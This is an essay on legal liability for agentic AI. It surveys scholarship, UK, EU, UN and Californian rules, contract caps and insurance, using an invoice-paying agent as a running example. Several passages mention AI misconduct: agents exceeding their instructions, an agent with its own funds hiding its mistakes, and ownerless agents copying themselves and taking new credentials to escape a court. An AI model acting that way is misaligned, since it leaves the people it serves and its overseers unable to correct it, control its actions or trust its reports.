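Deborah DeMott was the sole reporter (lead author) for the current edition of the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the American law on people who act for others. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, she argues that the word "agent" has misled people. Mik (2026) reviews the article with approval in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. In law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts the principal's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software meets none of these conditions, however complex it is. DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either.

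If an AI agent is not a legal person, it is hard for a company to shift blame to it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay compensation.

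DeMott would still borrow some ideas from agency law, such as apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably rely on an agent's apparent permission. Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier to accept a new delivery charge, although its delegation of authority forbids it to accept legal terms. The supplier has never seen the delegation. If the company presented the agent as able to settle such matters, apparent authority would give the supplier a basis for holding the company to the charge.

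Mik doubts this is necessary. If the agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does. Apparent authority also depends on the outsider seeing two parties, a principal and its agent. A shopper on Amazon's website probably doesn't think of Amazon and its shopping bot as separate, and the doctrine fits even less well when an agent works out of sight or deals with another agent.

The objection is persuasive for websites, but apparent authority also limits what an outsider can claim. A supplier that knew the agent had misread a price could not reasonably believe that the company had agreed to that price. A rule that made users responsible for their tools would need a similar exception.

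DeMott also warns that if the law did recognise AI systems as agents, the rule of imputed knowledge would apply to them. Under that rule, a principal is generally treated as knowing whatever its agent knows that is material to the agent's work. Suppose a supplier adds a line to its March invoice warning that criminals are sending false bank details in its name. The invoice agent processes the invoice, but no human reads the warning. In April an employee approves a payment to one of the false accounts. The company would be treated as having known about the fraud when it paid.

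The rule could simplify litigation, because the other side would not have to prove which employee knew what. Mik urges caution, since the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and information stored in a model's weights is hard to extract. That is less of a problem for the warning in the example, which the decision log would contain word for word. It is harder to decide whether a company should also be treated as knowing everything an agent could have inferred from thousands of documents.

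An American case shows why it matters whether the alleged agent is software or a company. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the theory is that Workday's tool functioned as the employers' agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Workday itself as the alleged agent. That description is compatible with DeMott's view, because Workday is a company and can pay damages.

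### Agency law as a guide

Kolt uses agency law to work out what rules AI agents need, without claiming that it applies to them directly. Applied carelessly, agency law would perversely let a company reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs generally depends on how much control the principal has over the agent.

Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the earlier example of the misread tables, the developer knew about the weakness and probably has the most money, and the provider could have added a check on the totals. Kolt's test would place most of the loss on these two companies, although the customer usually has a contract only with the provider.

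Another rule from the Restatement makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A similar rule for AI could make a company liable for letting a new model make live payments without testing it. Kolt is less sure about the usual practice of limiting liability to foreseeable harm, because AI agents can behave in ways nobody predicted.

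Agency law also holds specialists to a higher standard, which would mean expecting more of an agent built to pay invoices than of a general-purpose one. This seems fair, but Kolt warns that it might discourage large developers from building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller companies with fewer resources to make the agents safe.

Agency law also deals with one principal and one agent at a time. *AI Agents are not ready* lists the trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users who all shape what an AI agent does. For example, a provider might instruct the invoice agent to prefer a payment service that pays the provider a commission, while the customer would think the agent worked only for the customer. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, concludes that current agency law lacks adequate tools for agents with such hidden principals, but would adapt the law rather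 than abandon it.

Technical design can partly substitute for holding the agent liable. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably constraining an AI agent more firmly than the law constrains a human one. The payment system's limits on the invoice agent are an example. Such controls prevent losses, but they do not compensate anyone when a loss still occurs.

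### Duties, registration and assets for agents

Other scholars would give agents some legal status of their own. The most limited proposal, in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), would make AI agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights. The law already protects some beings that have no duties, such as young children, so O'Keefe et al. see no contradiction in giving agents duties without rights. They answer the objection that agents are only tools by imagining a knife that could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require that knife to do so, they argue, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing.

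Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, such as intent, but O'Keefe et al. argue that courts usually infer people's intentions from their conduct and could do something similar for software. Developers and users would remain accountable and would have to make sure that their agents follow the law. According to the reasoning quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), agency law assumes that human agents must obey the law themselves, which stops principals from profiting by passing harm on to others. If AI agents had no such duty, a company could escape that restraint by replacing its staff with software.

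This gives courts a standard for judging what an agent did. It doesn't provide any money, and O'Keefe et al. do not claim that their proposal should change the rules on who pays.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can separate, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or any claim to be conscious. The paper's model is maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim.

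For agents with known owners, Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium". In Roman law, the peculium was a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover damage it might do. An agent could also have to register to do business, and a court could revoke that registration.

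In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each agent as a legal object, rather than a legal person, and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each action against machine-readable legal terms as the agent acted, and could withdraw the agent's authority. Existing protocols can establish that an agent has technical permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. The design still needs testing and, in most places, new legislation.

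Governments have not adopted any of these proposals in full. In Britain, the Law Commission raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a discussion paper mentioned in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, but the guidance that followed took a different approach.

### What the law says in December 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. It is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most AI harms. It sees contract as the main way of dividing liability along an AI supply chain, according to Freshfields'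 *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

Replacing a clerk with an agent removes one protection for outsiders. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. The taskforce concludes that this vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI system, because vicarious liability only makes one person answer for another. So an outsider harmed by an agent will often have to show that the company behind it was careless or broke a contract. Duties that the law does not let anyone delegate are an exception. A hospital, for example, has such a duty to treat patients safely, so it would probably be liable for harm from its AI even if it had used the AI carefully.

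The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that many AI errors may be unforeseeable. But Blycha and colleagues point out that courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Companies have published accounts of many incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. A business whose agent makes payments would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a wrong payment.

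According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a court may also reduce a user's damages if the user ignored warnings or failed to intervene when errors first appeared. A company that receives ten complaints about misdirected payments and leaves its agent running might therefore recover less for any payments misdirected after that.

According to Freshfields' summary, careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than developers of general-purpose models. The company with the invoice agent should expect to claim against the provider that built the agent, and only rarely against the model's developer.

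In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws on contracts made by software. It has no force until a country enacts it. According to Reed and colleagues, it makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was not acting as intended. If the invoice agent ordered 100 printers instead of 10, the company would normally have to honour the order. It probably would not if the agent ordered 10,000 for an office of 50 people, because the seller should have realised something was wrong. The rule protects outsiders much as apparent authority does, without treating software as a legal agent.

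The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A court may consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. It compensates individuals, mainly for injury and for damage to property that they don't use solely for work, so it would not help a company recover a misdirected payment. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. In Britain, strict liability for products probably applies to AI mainly when it is part of a physical object, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

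A California law, AB 316, addresses the excuse that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026 it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. On 16 November 2026 the state also sued the OpenAI Foundation over several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, claiming that the foundation had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

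### Whom the customer can hold to each duty

None of these rules makes an agent pay, so what a customer can enforce depends on the person or company behind the agent. In the table, "customer" means the company that has to pay the invoices.

| Duty | A provider uses agents to perform the service | The customer runs its own agent | The operator is missing or has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make good a wrong payment | Provider, up to any cap | Usually nobody; the licensor only if it broke one of its few promises | Nobody, unless an insurer or guarantor is liable |
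| Meet an accuracy target | Provider | Nobody outside the company | Nobody in practice |
| Keep logs and open them | Provider; the developer only if its contract allows | The company's own staff; the developer for little or nothing | Perhaps a bank or hosting company, through a court order |
| Report faults | Provider | The developer, only as far as its terms require | Nobody in practice |
| Help with a handover | Provider | The developer, usually just for notice that it is retiring a model | Nobody in practice |
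| Pay the seller what the invoice says | The customer | The customer | The customer |

The last row is the same in every column because the seller's contract is with the customer. If an agent sends the seller's $50,000 to somebody else, the customer still owes the seller $50,000, no matter who ran the agent.

When a provider performs the service, the agent's lack of legal personhood makes little difference to the customer's claims, because the provider promised the result. The contract should make the provider expressly responsible for everything its agents do, including anything outside their instructions, so that nobody has to argue about agency law.

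A company that runs its own agent has almost nobody to claim against. It can discipline an employee who set a payment limit wrongly, but the employee could not repay a large loss. It has to protect itself through technical limits, monitoring and insurance.

If the operator cannot be found, the company may have no contract with it, as when a stranger's agent sends false invoices. The company may have a right to sue for fraud, but that is little use when nobody can find the defendant. It can also ask its bank to recall the payment, which is most likely to work if it asks within hours of paying. A provider without the assets to pay damages is easier to guard against, because the company can examine the provider's accounts before signing.

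### How much a solvent provider has to pay

Even a provider with plenty of money rarely accepts unlimited liability. Harvey and colleagues report that American outsourcing contracts usually cap damages at 18 to 36 months' charges. For a provider that charges $20,000 a month to process invoices, the cap would be between $360,000 and $720,000. If the agent reached its limit of $500,000 a day and misdirected every payment for two days, the loss would be $1 million, which is more than the cap.

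A liability cap may apply to each claim or to the whole contract. If a $720,000 cap covers the whole contract and the provider pays $500,000 in the first year, only $220,000 remains for the rest of the term. Some contracts renew the cap every year or two. Others let the customer terminate if its losses reach a certain share of the cap and the provider refuses to restore the cap in full.

These contracts also tend to limit claims to "direct" damages. The $50,000 that went to the wrong account would probably qualify. If the unpaid seller then stopped delivering steel and the customer's factory closed for a week, the provider would probably call the lost production indirect and refuse to pay for it. To avoid that argument, the customer can list in the contract the losses that count as direct, such as misdirected payments, late-payment charges, bank fees and staff time spent on corrections.

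Harvey and colleagues explain that outsourcing indemnities typically cover only claims by outsiders, while the customer has to sue for breach of contract to recover its own losses. If the agent revealed one supplier's bank details to another and the first supplier sued, an indemnity could cover the customer's legal costs and any damages, but it might not cover a simple overpayment. The contract should also state whether indemnity payments count toward the liability cap.

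If a vendor supplies an agent "as is", the agent can perform badly without the vendor breaching the contract, so the customer may have no claim for the liability cap to limit. Negotiating a higher cap may therefore gain the customer very little if the disclaimer stays in place.

Disclaimers bind only the companies that agree to them. PYMNTS quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also examine a disclaimer closely if the party relying on it designed or controlled the agent. But a business customer that signed the terms shouldn't count on a court to release it from them.

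### When the provider cannot pay

A customer can usually terminate the contract if the provider becomes insolvent, but to recover any money it must claim alongside the provider's other creditors. Suppose a failed provider has $300,000 left after paying its secured lenders and the costs of the insolvency, and owes its remaining creditors, including the customer, $3 million. Each gets 10 cents on the dollar, so a customer with a valid claim for $500,000 receives $50,000.

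AI agents make this outcome more likely for small providers. If a provider serves 20 customers with the same model, a single fault could produce 20 claims of $500,000, totaling $10 million, against annual fees of $4.8 million. Each customer might have checked that the provider could pay one $500,000 claim without asking about the other customers' claims.

The customer can ask for a source of payment that does not depend on the provider's survival. A parent company might guarantee the provider's obligations, or a bank might issue a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay the customer if the customer presents certain documents. The provider could also leave several months' fees in an account that neither side controls alone. It will probably raise its price to cover the cost of any of these arrangements.

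Some outsourcing contracts also require a provider that cannot perform, for instance after a disaster, to pay the extra cost of a substitute. This protects the customer if the provider is still solvent, but an insolvent provider can't pay that cost either.

### Insurance

Insurance can pay for losses that a provider or customer cannot afford, but ordinary policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. A provider's liability policy normally pays only when the provider is legally liable, so the insurer may owe nothing if the contract disclaims that liability. A customer that runs its own agent needs a policy that covers its own losses, but a policy against hacking or theft might not cover a payment that an authorised agent sends to the wrong firm.

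Insurers have also begun to separate AI from other risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies, so a company has to check its own policy at each renewal. Armilla, by contrast, began selling cover in 2025, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for claims and losses that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. To claim on such cover, a company needs a record of how well its agent performed when the policy began, as it does for a service level.

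Insurers have the same difficulty with shared models as providers do. Suppose 20 companies each have a 1% chance of a $2 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all 20 would pay more than $4 million in a year only about once in 1,000 years. If all 20 use the same model and a fault hits them together, the insurer would pay $40 million once in 100 years. The average annual cost is $400,000 in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital for the second case and will charge more or set lower limits.

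Blycha and colleagues connect this to the debate over strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for its harm regardless of fault. They warn that companies might stop using agents if the law imposed it without giving them a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Records that link each agent to a responsible person and show what the agent did would help insurers price the cover.

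### Whether personhood would help

Making the invoice agent a legal person would let a customer sue it, but a judgment against an agent with no assets is worth nothing. Even if the agent had assets, Claudio Zucca objects, owners could avoid liability by giving their agents very little capital. Suppose an operator puts $10,000 into its agent's account, collects the agent's earnings every evening and tells customers to claim against the agent. If the agent causes a loss of $500,000, its victims get $10,000 and the operator keeps the earnings it has collected.

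Leibo and colleagues would require an agent to have enough capital or insurance before it may operate. The amount would have to reflect the harm the agent could do. If an agent can pay out $500,000 a day, a $500,000 fund covers one day in which every payment is wrong. If tying up that money costs 8% a year, the annual cost is $40,000, a sixth of what the provider earns from the customer. The fund would be too small if a fault lasted a week, so monitoring that catches faults sooner would reduce the capital an agent needs.

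A government could, however, impose the same requirement on operators without making agents legal persons. Many countries require motorists to have insurance, though cars are not legal persons. When the operator is known, personhood adds little to the compensation a victim can get, and may reduce it if the operator's liability is then limited to the agent's fund.

Some supporters think giving an agent property could also deter bad behaviour. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that the agent would then have something to lose. Kolt, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, argues that an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An invoice agent that had to pay for its mistakes from its own account, for example, would have a reason to hide them. A fund can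 compensate victims whether or not the agent values the money, so the safer design is a fund that the agent cannot control and does not try to protect.

The case for personhood is stronger when no operator can be found. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They expect such cases to be common. There is little sign of that yet, but Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A law requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help people harmed by an agent whose sponsor had died or that never had one.

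The comparison with ships is limited because an agent, unlike a ship that a court holds in port, can be replaced overnight. It can copy itself and acquire new credentials, leaving the court with a worthless file. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and suggest that companies supplying the underlying models could refuse to serve agents without a valid registration. That might work for models that run only on their developers' computers, but it would be much harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

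Rajagopalan's history suggests another difficulty. Even if a court recognised an ownerless agent as a person, the court would still need a human to answer questions, hand over records and carry out its orders, and an ownerless agent has no such human. The court could appoint an administrator to take control of any money it found, but it could do the same for abandoned property without recognising the property as a person.

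Payment is probably the best point at which to act, because an agent can't profit from fraud without receiving money somewhere. Blycha and colleagues recommend that organisations deal only with registered agents. The company with the invoice agent could apply this by accepting invoices from a new supplier's agent only after confirming which company is behind it, and by paying only into a bank account in that company's name. A fraudster could still register a shell company, so the buyer should also hold payment for large orders from unfamiliar sellers until the goods arrive.
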